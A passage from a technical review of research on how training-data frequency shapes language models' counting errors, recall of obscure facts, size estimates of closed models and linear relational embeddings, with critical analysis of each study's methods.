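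A simpler task avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list, so it first had to find that number. It did so correctly when the last number was 1.05, but when the last number was 8.26, it gave the previous number, 1.81. Over many such lists, the model was clearly more accurate when the correct number began with 1 or 2 than when it began with 8 or 9, although picking out the last item takes no arithmetic.

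Shao and colleagues traced the preference to individual neurons in the models' later layers. The total strength of the neurons that favour each digit correlated at 0.95 with the digit's frequency in the corpus, though a correlation over at most ten digits is easy to overrate. When they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, the models wrote 1 less often, but accuracy hardly changed. On simple equations, 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers changed from wrong to right. Its overall accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% must have changed from right to wrong. Disturbing an uncertain model in almost any way could have a similar effect, so the corrected answers are weak evidence that the preference causes many errors.

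The digit counts come from OLMo's data, but the analysis of first errors had to leave OLMo out because it writes several digits as a single token. The counts are therefore a proxy for digit frequency in the training text of models such as Mistral-7B, which is closed.

### Where 205 models lose count

Testing frontier models on counting now requires longer sequences. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter occurred. They started with one item and added more until the model, which could not use tools, was mostly wrong. Their measure, *counting capacity*, is the length up to which a model gives the exact answer more often than not. Testing all the proprietary models cost about $200.

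The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, GPT-5.4 reached 208 without reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 95. Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 could count to about 620, but Claude Opus 4.7 reached only about 157.

Accuracy usually stayed near 100% as the number of items increased, then fell sharply. Claude Fable 5 went from at least 80% correct at 313 items to at most 20% at 345. If the frequency of numbers in text were the main cause, accuracy should decline gradually as the numbers become rarer, with peaks at round values.

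Changing the string gives better evidence because it leaves the correct answers the same. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) separated them. The frequency of the answer can't explain this difference. The rarity of the format might, but separating the letters with spaces, which are common, also lowered the capacity of all six models that Dai and Fan ran on their own computers. Rare separators also didn't always lower capacity, since section signs left it almost unchanged in three of the 16 models tested through their developers' services.

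Reasoning helps models a lot with rare ciphers, but here the median change in capacity was zero across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off. The median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Dai and Fan suggest that a running total is of little use when all the items look the same, because the model cannot tell which item the total has reached.

### Round answers and missing hundreds

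Beyond the limit, wrong answers that were off by more than ten clustered at round values, and a model could give the same round value for many different lengths. A model that favours common numerals would do this when it has only a rough idea of the length. But people also use round numbers for estimates, so a model might have learned that convention instead. To separate these explanations, a researcher could choose pairs of equally round numbers that differ in how often people write them, and check whether wrong answers favour the more common one.

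The preferred answers also differed between models, enough that Dai and Fan could use them to identify which models a reseller was actually providing. Number frequencies on the public web can't fully explain these preferences, since most developers train on much the same web text.

In the second pattern, an answer missed the true count by a fixed amount, often exactly 100. Training frequency does not predict this. An answer of 197 for 297 items is not round, and a rough estimate of the length should rule it out. A preference for 1 as the first digit could produce this error, but some models gave answers about 100 too high.

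Dai and Fan tested whether these errors arise when the model writes out its answer. They asked for the count in ordinary digits, in English words, as four digits with spaces between them, or as the last digit alone. If the errors occur because the model tends to produce familiar strings of digits, they should be less common in an unfamiliar format such as "0 1 9 9". The table shows the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the only one of the seven suitable models that made errors of exactly 100.

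| Format of the answer | Errors beyond the limit | Exactly 100 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 47 | 32 |
| English words | 62 | 31 |
| Digits with spaces | 58 | 42 |

The error was common in every format. When asked only for the last digit, the model was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths up to 479. It evidently counted the units correctly but dropped a whole hundred, which looks like a slip in a counting procedure, not a bias toward a familiar answer. The slip may have occurred in its reasoning, which had a median length of 1,800 tokens. Dai and Fan did not run this test on a model that answers immediately and can count to several hundred. Gemma 4 26B, which answered immediately, made a similar but smaller mistake. Its most common wrong answer was ten too low in both digits and words.

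Changing the format did not consistently raise or lower the limit either. Across the seven models, the capacity with English words was between 0.80 and 1.28 times the capacity with digits, with a median of 1.00.

### What remains readable after the answer fails

Dai and Fan also studied the internal activity of six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of this activity, to predict the number of items so far. Within a model's counting capacity, the rounded prediction from the early layers was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time. At the last layer, accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower.

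Beyond the limit, the early prediction still rose as items were added, but at only 30% to 50% of its previous rate in five models and hardly at all in the sixth. No layer gave the exact count any longer, and the last layer's prediction fell as the true count rose. The models therefore contained only a rough estimate of the quantity, not an exact count that was missing from the output. A bias toward familiar numbers should influence the answer most when the estimate is rough.

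A probe can find information that the model does not use. When Dai and Fan changed the activity along the probe's direction at the last position in the prompt, the answer stayed the same. Changing it across all the items in the middle layers shifted the answer in three of the six models, so in those models the count seems to build up across the items before it reaches the end of the prompt.

### Eleven words counted as twelve

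In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a model does seem to retain the exact count. They gave seven open-weight models lists of 3 to 15 words and asked for the number of items. Qwen 2.5-32B did well on most even lengths and badly on the longer odd ones. The table shows its accuracy on lists of common words and the accuracy of a linear probe on its last layer.

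| Words in the list | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Probe | 93% | 85% | 75% | 85% | 88% | 93% |

For lists of 11 words, the model usually answered 12. Across all seven models, the probe recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong, compared with about 7% for probes fitted to shuffled counts. But a probe fitted to lists of up to ten words predicted about ten for all longer lists and was never right.

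Frequency does not easily explain the errors, even though people often count things in dozens and seldom in elevens. Only four of the seven models did much worse on odd lengths than on even ones, and the most common wrong answer from OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.1 70B was 11, which Qwen avoided.

Ait Hou and colleagues could check the explanation directly for OLMo because its training text is public. In a sample of 50,000 documents, how often a number appeared correlated at 0.66 with the model's accuracy on lists of that length. For lists of eight or more items, the correlation was −0.12. The 0.66 correlation probably arises because short lists are easy to count and small numbers are common. Size and frequency are confounded in the same way in the arithmetic results.

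Post-training also changed the errors. In Qwen 2.5-32B, the accuracy gap between even and odd lengths on common words grew from 47 points after pre-training to 77 points after instruction tuning. OLMo's wrong answers were mostly 4, 5 or 6 after pre-training but shifted towards larger numbers later. The researchers searched the data for one stage of OLMo's post-training and found no excess of the number it came to favour, so the origin of this bias is unknown, and a web count could not have predicted it.

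Rare words did not consistently make lists harder to count. Averaged over all lengths, Llama 3.1 70B counted 71% of the rare-word lists correctly and 43% of the common-word lists, while Qwen 2.5-72B counted 80% of the rare-word lists correctly and 86% of the common-word lists. All seven models did better on random strings of letters and digits than on common words, possibly because the strings are easier to tell apart. These results fit McCoy and colleagues' expectation that the input's frequency matters less than the answer's.

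When Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B wrote out the items first, they counted about 98% to 100% of the lists correctly, and the gap between odd and even lengths disappeared. But a reasoning model derived from Qwen still had a 39-point gap when it used its ordinary reasoning.

Given a list of 11 words and the first digit of the answer, 1, Qwen 2.5-32B assigned a probability of 89% to 2 as the next digit and 11% to 1. Its middle layers favoured the correct digit, but later layers reversed that preference. Reversing and halving the output of one late component corrected about 20% of the model's errors on the longer odd lengths. The same change corrected only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which also tended to give a nearby even number for an odd one. The similar errors in the two models therefore apparently have different internal causes.

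## Recall of rare facts

A model can decode a rare cipher by breaking the work into common steps, but it can't work out the name of an obscure band's bassist that way. Accuracy on *long-tail facts*, meaning facts about people, places and things that few texts mention, should therefore still depend on training frequency, even in models that handle rare ciphers easily. Developers also can't fix this weakness with as little effort as a weakness in reverse alphabetical order, because a model has to learn each obscure fact separately.

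In 2022, Alex Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, an early test of how well models recall rare facts. They used templates to turn Wikidata statements into about 14,000 short questions, and ranked the subjects by Wikipedia page views. Models were unreliable on the less popular subjects, and looking up a relevant text helped when they couldn't recall the answer. This matched what Kandpal and colleagues found when they counted documents. The models of 2022 are long out of date, so PopQA's results are now mainly of historical interest.

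### What GPT-5 writes about rivers, disasters and cars

In a more recent test, *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked models to write about 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They divided each category into three tiers with equal total page views. The top tier for rivers contains only 81 of the roughly 41,000 rivers with an English Wikipedia article, including the Yangtze and the Jordan. The bottom tiers include the River Yare in England and the Moskvitch 402, a Soviet car.

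A program split each answer into about 25 to 30 statements and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia article. The table gives the share of statements the article supported, for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

| Subject | GPT-5, well-known | GPT-5, middle | GPT-5, obscure | Llama 3 8B, well-known | Llama 3 8B, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
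| Disasters | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Cars | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Braslavski and colleagues describe GPT-5 as slightly less sensitive to popularity than the small models. This is true when sensitivity is measured in percentage points, but not consistently when it is measured in odds. For disasters, GPT-5's odds of making a supported statement were 4.3 times higher for well-known subjects than for obscure ones, compared with 3.4 times for Llama. For rivers and cars, Llama's ratio was higher. GPT-5 was still far more accurate at every level of popularity.

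The checking method probably exaggerates the gap. An obscure river tends to have a short article, so a true statement about it is more likely to lack support there. When the researchers added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, GPT-5's gap between well-known and obscure subjects shrank by more than 40% for all three kinds of subject, but this smaller gap is no more trustworthy than the larger one. Most of the change came from lower scores for well-known subjects, which adding evidence should not cause. The checker reads only the five paragraphs that seem most relevant, so paragraphs from the added pages probably displaced better ones.

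River lengths allow a check that doesn't depend on how long the article is. Measured against Wikidata, GPT-5's root-mean-square error was 51 km for the best-known rivers and 99 km for obscure ones, even though obscure rivers are generally shorter. The true difference may be larger, because GPT-5 often left the length out, and a model that omits its least certain answers will look more accurate. The researchers could compare lengths for 420 obscure rivers from GPT-5 and 496 from Llama. Wikidata also has errors, such as listing the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long instead of 156.

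In Chinese, GPT-5's gap was only 5 to 15 points, but its scores for well-known subjects were already no higher than 0.50. The checker was also less reliable in Chinese. On translated test data, it accepted 54% of statements, while human judges accepted 62%.

### GPT-5.4 says more about popular subjects

A model can do badly on an obscure subject by making false statements or by leaving things out. Giordano and Razniewski measured both for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, on 600 subjects grouped by number of Wikidata statements. They used precision, the share of the model's statements that the reference texts support, and recall, the share of the statements in those texts that the model also makes.

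| Popularity | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

GPT-5.4 covered more of the facts about popular subjects, as a frequency effect predicts, but its statements about them were less often correct. A likely cause is the prompt, which asked for 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that has to produce a long list will include facts it is less sure of. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied these numbers for the same subjects. Moving from the shortest lists to longer ones raised GPT-5.4's recall from 21% to 27% and lowered its precision from 66% to between 52% and 55%. The prompt alone can therefore raise recall and lower precision, the same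 directions of change as in the table.

DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, received the same prompt and improved on both measures as popularity rose. The rise in precision is better evidence of a frequency effect, because longer lists should have lowered it. Researchers would have to ask for the same number of facts about every subject to find out whether GPT-5.4's precision really falls as popularity rises.

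The same study included 100 nonexistent subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait", whose training frequency should be zero. GPT-5.4 stated facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. A model that abstains on subjects missing from its training data will have high precision on obscure subjects, even if it recalls few facts about them. GPT-5.4 abstained more often than the other two, which could help explain its unusual pattern.

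### Fame and errors about scientists

A model choosing between two names might also prefer the more famous one, much as GPT-4 preferred familiar sentences when decoding ciphers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for this preference using 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a person in a way that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until the added fact that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics rules out Einstein.

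Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt included profiles of both candidates, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%, and most models made no errors. The difficulty is therefore in recalling the facts, or in using them once recalled, not in comparing two descriptions.

The researchers scored each scientist's fame by the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia article. A preference for famous names should cause more errors when the wrong candidate is the more famous of the two. The opposite happened for every model and setting, including these three:

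| Model | Errors when the wrong candidate is more famous | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that fame alone doesn't explain the errors. They propose that a frequent association, such as the one between a scientist and a certain award, can outweigh the rarer one needed to answer the question. They did not measure training frequency, so this is a conjecture.

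Their results count against a simple preference for famous names, but not against a frequency effect on recall. To rule out the wrong candidate, a model needs a fact about that person. Einstein is easy to rule out because many texts mention his Nobel Prize, while a little-known chemist would be harder to rule out on the basis of a minor medal. So if models recall facts about famous people better, they should make fewer errors when the wrong candidate is famous. Errors were also rarer when at least one candidate was in the top 1% by fame, falling from 10.9% to 5.1% for GPT-5.2 with high effort.

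According to the researchers, the models sometimes made errors despite knowing the facts, because they could answer yes-or-no questions about each candidate separately. GPT-5.2 with high effort answered both questions correctly in 53% of the cases where it later chose the wrong person. But a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, and "no" is a safe guess for most people and prizes, so the true share of errors made despite knowing the facts is probably lower.

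### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

If larger models remember more obscure facts, the facts a closed model remembers give a clue to its size. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many parameters their leading models have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates these numbers from the models' answers to 1,400 questions.

Storing the year a museum opened takes about 9 bits, or log₂(500), if the year could fall anywhere in a span of about five centuries. Earlier research estimated that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so each such date takes a few parameters, and a model that stores a great many of them can't be very small.

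This only gives a lower limit. The estimates themselves come from a straight line that Li fitted to the scores of 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = α × log₁₀(parameters) + β

For a closed model, Li measures the accuracy and solves the equation for the number of parameters:

estimated parameters = 10<sup>(accuracy − β) / α</sup>

Every tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points to recall of rare facts. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. For a closed model, the 90% range runs from about 0.31 to 3.2 times the estimated size.

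| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The questions come in seven tiers of 200. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one related paper, system, institution or co-author. The hardest of these concern researchers with only 10 to 50 citations. Li assigned questions to tiers using six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if a model with 235 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 32 billion did not. Li dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller model answered them correctly and a larger one missed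 them. A later check removed 89 more, mostly because two people or places shared a name.

Choosing questions this way builds some of the link between size and accuracy into the test, so the tiers are not an independent measure of training frequency. The selection can't explain the whole link, because the line also fits models from many companies that had no part in it. GPT-5.5 scored 67% on the sixth tier, and the best models scored only 22% to 28% on the seventh, so frontier models have not reached the test's ceiling. It is unknown how much rarer the seventh-tier facts are in anyone's training data than those in the sixth.

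The method also assumes that models answer when they can. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, tested without reasoning, has about 1.3 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.8 only 0.24 trillion. Li doesn't believe that the model shrank. The later version declines far more questions, and the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Refusals can change the estimate greatly because a ten-point drop in accuracy divides it by about four. Above one trillion parameters, where many of the closed models seem to lie, the fitted line is based on just two open-weight models.

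The most important assumption for frequency research is that closed models were trained on these facts about as often as the open-weight models were. Whether a model remembers a rare fact depends on both its size and how often the fact occurred in training. If a company trained on more academic papers, or repeated them more times, its model would seem larger than it is. Li in effect holds frequency constant to estimate size, so the same answers cannot also be used to estimate frequency.

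One result for open-weight models suggests that long-tail facts will remain hard for small models. On ordinary benchmarks, newer models match older ones with far fewer parameters. If the same held for Li's questions, models of a given size would gain about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training has evidently done little to improve recall of obscure facts in models of a fixed size.

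### Facts that models store but do not recall

A model may answer a question about an obscure fact wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but can't recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these two causes. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, makes the distinction from answers alone, so it also works on closed models.

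The dataset contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. One is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. One test of whether the model stored a fact gives it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and has it continue. A second test gives the same text followed by a question. The model was probably trained on this passage, so it should be able to reproduce the answer if it stored the fact.

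To test recall, they ask four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, in different words, and two are reverse questions, which give Paterson's name and ask for the band. A model answers every question eight times and passes it if more than half of the answers that can be graded are correct. The definitions are then:

- stored: the model passes at least one of the two storage tests
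- recalled: the model passes all four recall questions

The researchers use "thinking" to mean reasoning before the answer. They always test storage without thinking, because a model that reasons might work out or guess a fact it had not stored. They test recall both with and without thinking. The table shows results for five of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but never recalled |
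|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

By these definitions, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored nearly all the facts but failed to recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively, without thinking. The small and large Gemma models differ mainly in storage, which fits Li's finding that size determines how many facts a model can hold.

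Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of articles with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was much larger than the storage gap in 10 of the 13 models, and in frontier models it was often above 25 points. The researchers conclude that frontier models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

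These facts are only relatively rare, since each comes from an English Wikipedia article and developers value Wikipedia highly as training text. The best models miss most of Li's hardest questions, which concern people who may have no article at all. A model can store nearly all of Wikipedia and still have large gaps in its knowledge of things Wikipedia doesn't cover.

The storage test may also overestimate how much models have stored. A hundred words about a Scottish band of the 1980s narrow down the possible answers, and a large model will be better than a small one at guessing from such clues. Calderon and colleagues had a language model discard facts that seemed guessable, but they did not measure how often models guess correctly. They could measure this by running the same test on articles about events after a model's training ended. Any correct answers would have to be guesses, and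 subtracting their rate from the original score would give a better estimate of storage.

### How the pass rules affect the gap

The definition of recall is deliberately stricter than the definition of storage. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on at least one of two tests, because producing a fact even once suggests that the model has stored it. It counts as recalled only if the model succeeds on all four recall tests, so that the result doesn't depend on how the question is asked. Each rule is reasonable, but together they can make popularity seem to matter for recall and not for storage, even when it affects every question equally.

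Suppose a model passes each question independently with probability p, where p is 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones. Suppose p is the same for questions that test storage and questions that test recall. The chance of passing at least one of two questions is then 1 − (1 − p)², and the chance of passing all of four questions is p⁴.

| Rule | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
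| One question | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| At least one of two (storage) | 99.75% | 97.75% | 2 points |
| All four (recall) | 81.5% | 52.2% | 29 points |

A gap of 10 points on every question turns into 2 points for storage and 29 for recall. These figures closely resemble the published ones, even though in this example storage is no easier than recall and popularity affects both in the same way.

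Running the calculation backwards on Gemini 3 Pro gives the even stranger result that popularity would matter more for storage than for recall. If its questions were independent, its storage figures would correspond to pass rates of about 93% and 77% on a single storage test, a gap of 16 points. Its recall figures would correspond to 96% and 89% on a single recall question, a gap of 7 points.

A model that can name the bassist when asked one way can usually do so when asked another way, so the outcomes of questions about the same fact are not independent. If they always agreed, the rules would have no effect and the published gaps could stand as they are. Actual outcomes fall between these extremes, and the results for each direction give some idea of where. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about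 65%. The last figure would be 61% if the two directions were independent, and 74% if every fact that passed in reverse also passed directly. The two directions are therefore closer to independent than to interchangeable, and requiring both lowers the recall score considerably.

It is less clear how often two phrasings of the same question agree. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between formal and conversational phrasings, but two phrasings can have the same pass rate and still fail on different facts. If the two phrasings always agree, the two storage tests always agree, and the two directions are independent, Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap would fall to about 12 points for a single direction, compared with 5 points for storage. The recall gap would still be larger, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

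The published results can't settle the matter. They compare direct and reverse questions only for all facts together, and they compare popular and rare facts only after applying the pass rules. Calderon and colleagues varied the share of correct answers needed to pass a question and found much the same pattern, but this doesn't remove the difference between "at least one" and "all four".

Their data would allow a much better comparison. The second storage test is the article's text followed by the direct question, so the same question appears once with the text and once without it. Comparing the two pass rates for popular and rare facts would need no rule for combining questions. If removing the text lowered the pass rate much more for rare facts than for popular ones, that would be clear evidence that popularity affects recall as well as storage.

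Even then, a second difficulty would remain, because storage is so close to 100% that a ceiling effect hides differences. Going by the published figures, Gemini 3 Pro had failed to store 0.5% of the popular facts and 5.5% of the rare ones, so a rare fact was 11 times as likely to be missing. Among stored facts, it failed to recall 15.4% of the popular ones and 36.7% of the rare ones, a ratio of only 2.4. Measured by these ratios, rarity affects storage more than recall.

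The claim that most failures are failures of recall has stronger support. Out of 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro failed to store five or six, and it stored about 35 others that it did not recall. The exact number of recall failures depends on the strict rule. For 40% to 50% of the facts counted as not recalled, frontier models failed only on the reverse questions. For example, the model named the bassist in both phrasings but failed to name the band. Even on direct questions alone, though, GPT-5 failed on 17% of the facts it had stored, more than three times the share it had failed to store.

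Multiple-choice questions support the idea that the missing answers are in the model. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Models can pick out the band's name even when they can't produce it. Some of that may be elimination, since a model that has stored the line-ups of the other three bands can choose correctly without any information about the fourth. Studies of small models can look for signs of a rare fact in the model's internal activity instead of inferring it from answers.

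### Why thinking helps with rare facts

Thinking helped models answer WikiProfile's questions even though the questions require no calculation. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often. It might let the model deduce the fact from others. Or it might lead the model to recall related material that makes the stored fact easier to reach, as when a model asked about Oasis's first concert begins by recalling the band's early days in Manchester.

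More variety doesn't explain the improvement in models trained to reason, because their answers became more consistent, with more of the eight attempts correct. Variety may explain the results for the Gemma models, which had no such training and reasoned only because the prompt told them to. When they reasoned, they were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right nearly every time. Deduction is harder to rule out, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the facts needed to deduce it. The researchers prefer the third explanation because the questions need no chain of reasoning. This explanation is close to Kambhampati's view of written reasoning.

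Li's results also suggest that thinking helps models recall facts they already store but doesn't add new ones. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points. The gain was largest for questions of medium difficulty and disappeared in the hardest tier, where the models probably don't store most of the facts. Thinking lowered some models' scores, by as much as 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, largely because they declined more questions.

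Calderon and colleagues report that thinking narrows the gap in recall between popular and rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, which reduced the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. But popular facts had less room to improve, and thinking removed a larger share of their failures. The failure rate fell from 15.4% to about 4% on popular facts and from 36.7% to about 17% on rare ones. Without thinking, the model was 2.4 times as likely to fail on a rare fact as on a popular one, and with thinking it was about four times as likely.

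## What small open models show about frequency inside the network

WikiProfile infers from a model's answers which facts the model has stored, whereas studies of open models can compare internal activity with counts from the training text. Most of these studies use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but several of the findings are precise enough to test on larger ones.

### A straight-line approximation of recall

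A language model passes its input through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of several thousand numbers, called its *hidden state*. For the input "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state of the subject's last token at a middle layer. Let o be the hidden state of the last word, "the", at the final layer, from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". Everything the network does in between is a complicated function:

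o = F(s)

A *linear relational embedding* (LRE) replaces F with one simple map for a whole relation, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. This is like replacing a short piece of a curve with its tangent. The curve x² has the value 9 and the slope 6 at x = 3, so near that point it is roughly 9 + 6(x − 3). At x = 3.1 this gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but at x = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25.

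For vectors, the slope is a table of numbers called the *Jacobian*, J, which records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Near an example subject with hidden state s₁, the first-order approximation is

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁) = J₁s + [F(s₁) − J₁s₁]

Averaging this over several examples, usually eight, gives the LRE:

o ≈ Ws + b

where W is the average of the Jacobians and b is the average of the terms in square brackets. One W can serve a whole relation only if the slopes at different subjects are similar.

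In practice, researchers also multiply W by a constant, β, because the plain average underestimates the slope. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the average of F over the examples is the same for every subject. Without β, this average tends to dominate, so the map returns much the same object for every subject. According to *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), the linear relational embedding that Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1986 had neither b nor β.

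An LRE has two scores. *Faithfulness* is how often the LRE predicts the same token as the model itself, whether or not that token is correct. *Causality* tests the map in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, a researcher takes the final state for a guitarist, o′, works out what change in the subject would produce it, and edits the subject's hidden state:

s′ = s + W⁺(o′ − o)

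W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the closest thing to an inverse that such a matrix has. The model then continues from the edited state. The causality score is the share of edits that change the model's prediction to the new object. A stricter version, *hard causality*, requires the new object to become the top prediction. Merullo and colleagues prefer causality because faithfulness can be high for trivial reasons, such as when a model early in training gives the same answer to nearly everything, which is easy to imitate.

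### Co-occurrence counts in three open models

Merullo and colleagues fitted LREs for 24 factual relations, including countries and their largest cities, companies and their chief executives, and people and their mothers. They used OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, which were trained on Dolma, and GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile. For the OLMo models they could reconstruct the training sequences in order, so they searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and counted how often each subject-object pair appeared in the same sequence. They repeated the measurements at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to the end.

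Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences in a relation, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Kandpal and colleagues had also found that accuracy was more strongly related to joint counts than to individual counts.

Average causality exceeded 0.9, which the team considers nearly perfectly linear, above roughly these numbers of co-occurrences:

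| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences per subject-object pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,000 |

The smaller OLMo model needed more exposure, but three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size.

The threshold is a number of occurrences, not a share of the corpus, and it was about the same early and late in training. If co-occurrences are spread evenly, a pair must appear together about 49,000 times in all of Dolma to reach 1,000 in the first 41 billion tokens. Relations this common already had good LREs at that point. This is useful evidence because a model improves in many ways as its counts rise during training, so a correlation across the whole of training could simply reflect general improvement.

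A test on another model would have to respect two limits of this claim. First, it concerns averages over a relation, so it does not imply that a single fact becomes linear at its thousandth mention. An obscure country's capital may fit a linear map that the model learned mainly from famous countries. Second, the threshold is sufficient but not necessary. Merullo and colleagues conclude that frequencies below it will not yield LREs, but some relations in their own results formed good LREs with fewer co-occurrences.

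The correlation also doesn't show that frequency causes linearity. Relations about countries are common in text, but they differ from relations about people's mothers in other ways too, such as the number of possible answers. Separating these factors would require training models on altered corpora, which the researchers considered too expensive. The correlation was only 0.42 for eight further commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit. Counting names is a poorer proxy for frequency in these relations, since a text can describe a historian's work without using the dataset's exact words for it.

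### Stars and their constellations

Relations that a model recalls well usually also have a good LRE. In the final OLMo-7B, a relation's causality score and the model's accuracy after five examples differed by 11 percentage points on average. The clearest exception is the relation between stars and their constellations, where OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time but the causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the corpus.

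So a model can answer questions about a rare relation without the simple internal map that common relations have. Merullo and colleagues leave open how it does this, but the stars' names may help. One star in the dataset is "rho01 Cnc", and Cnc is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. A model that has seen a few solved examples could read some of the answers off the names without remembering the stars. The task would then be partly decoding, and high accuracy on it would be weak evidence of recall.

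Rohweder and colleagues also found that in OLMo 3 7B, a newer open model, the hidden state for the same star, "rho01 Cnc", was most strongly associated with "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing". CNC stands for computerised numerical control, a way of running machine tools. A low LRE score for stars may therefore partly reflect names that the model connects with something else. The same problem occurs with obscure people. The hidden state for the actor Barry Sobel was associated with words that better fit Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi.

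### Predicting counts from internal measurements

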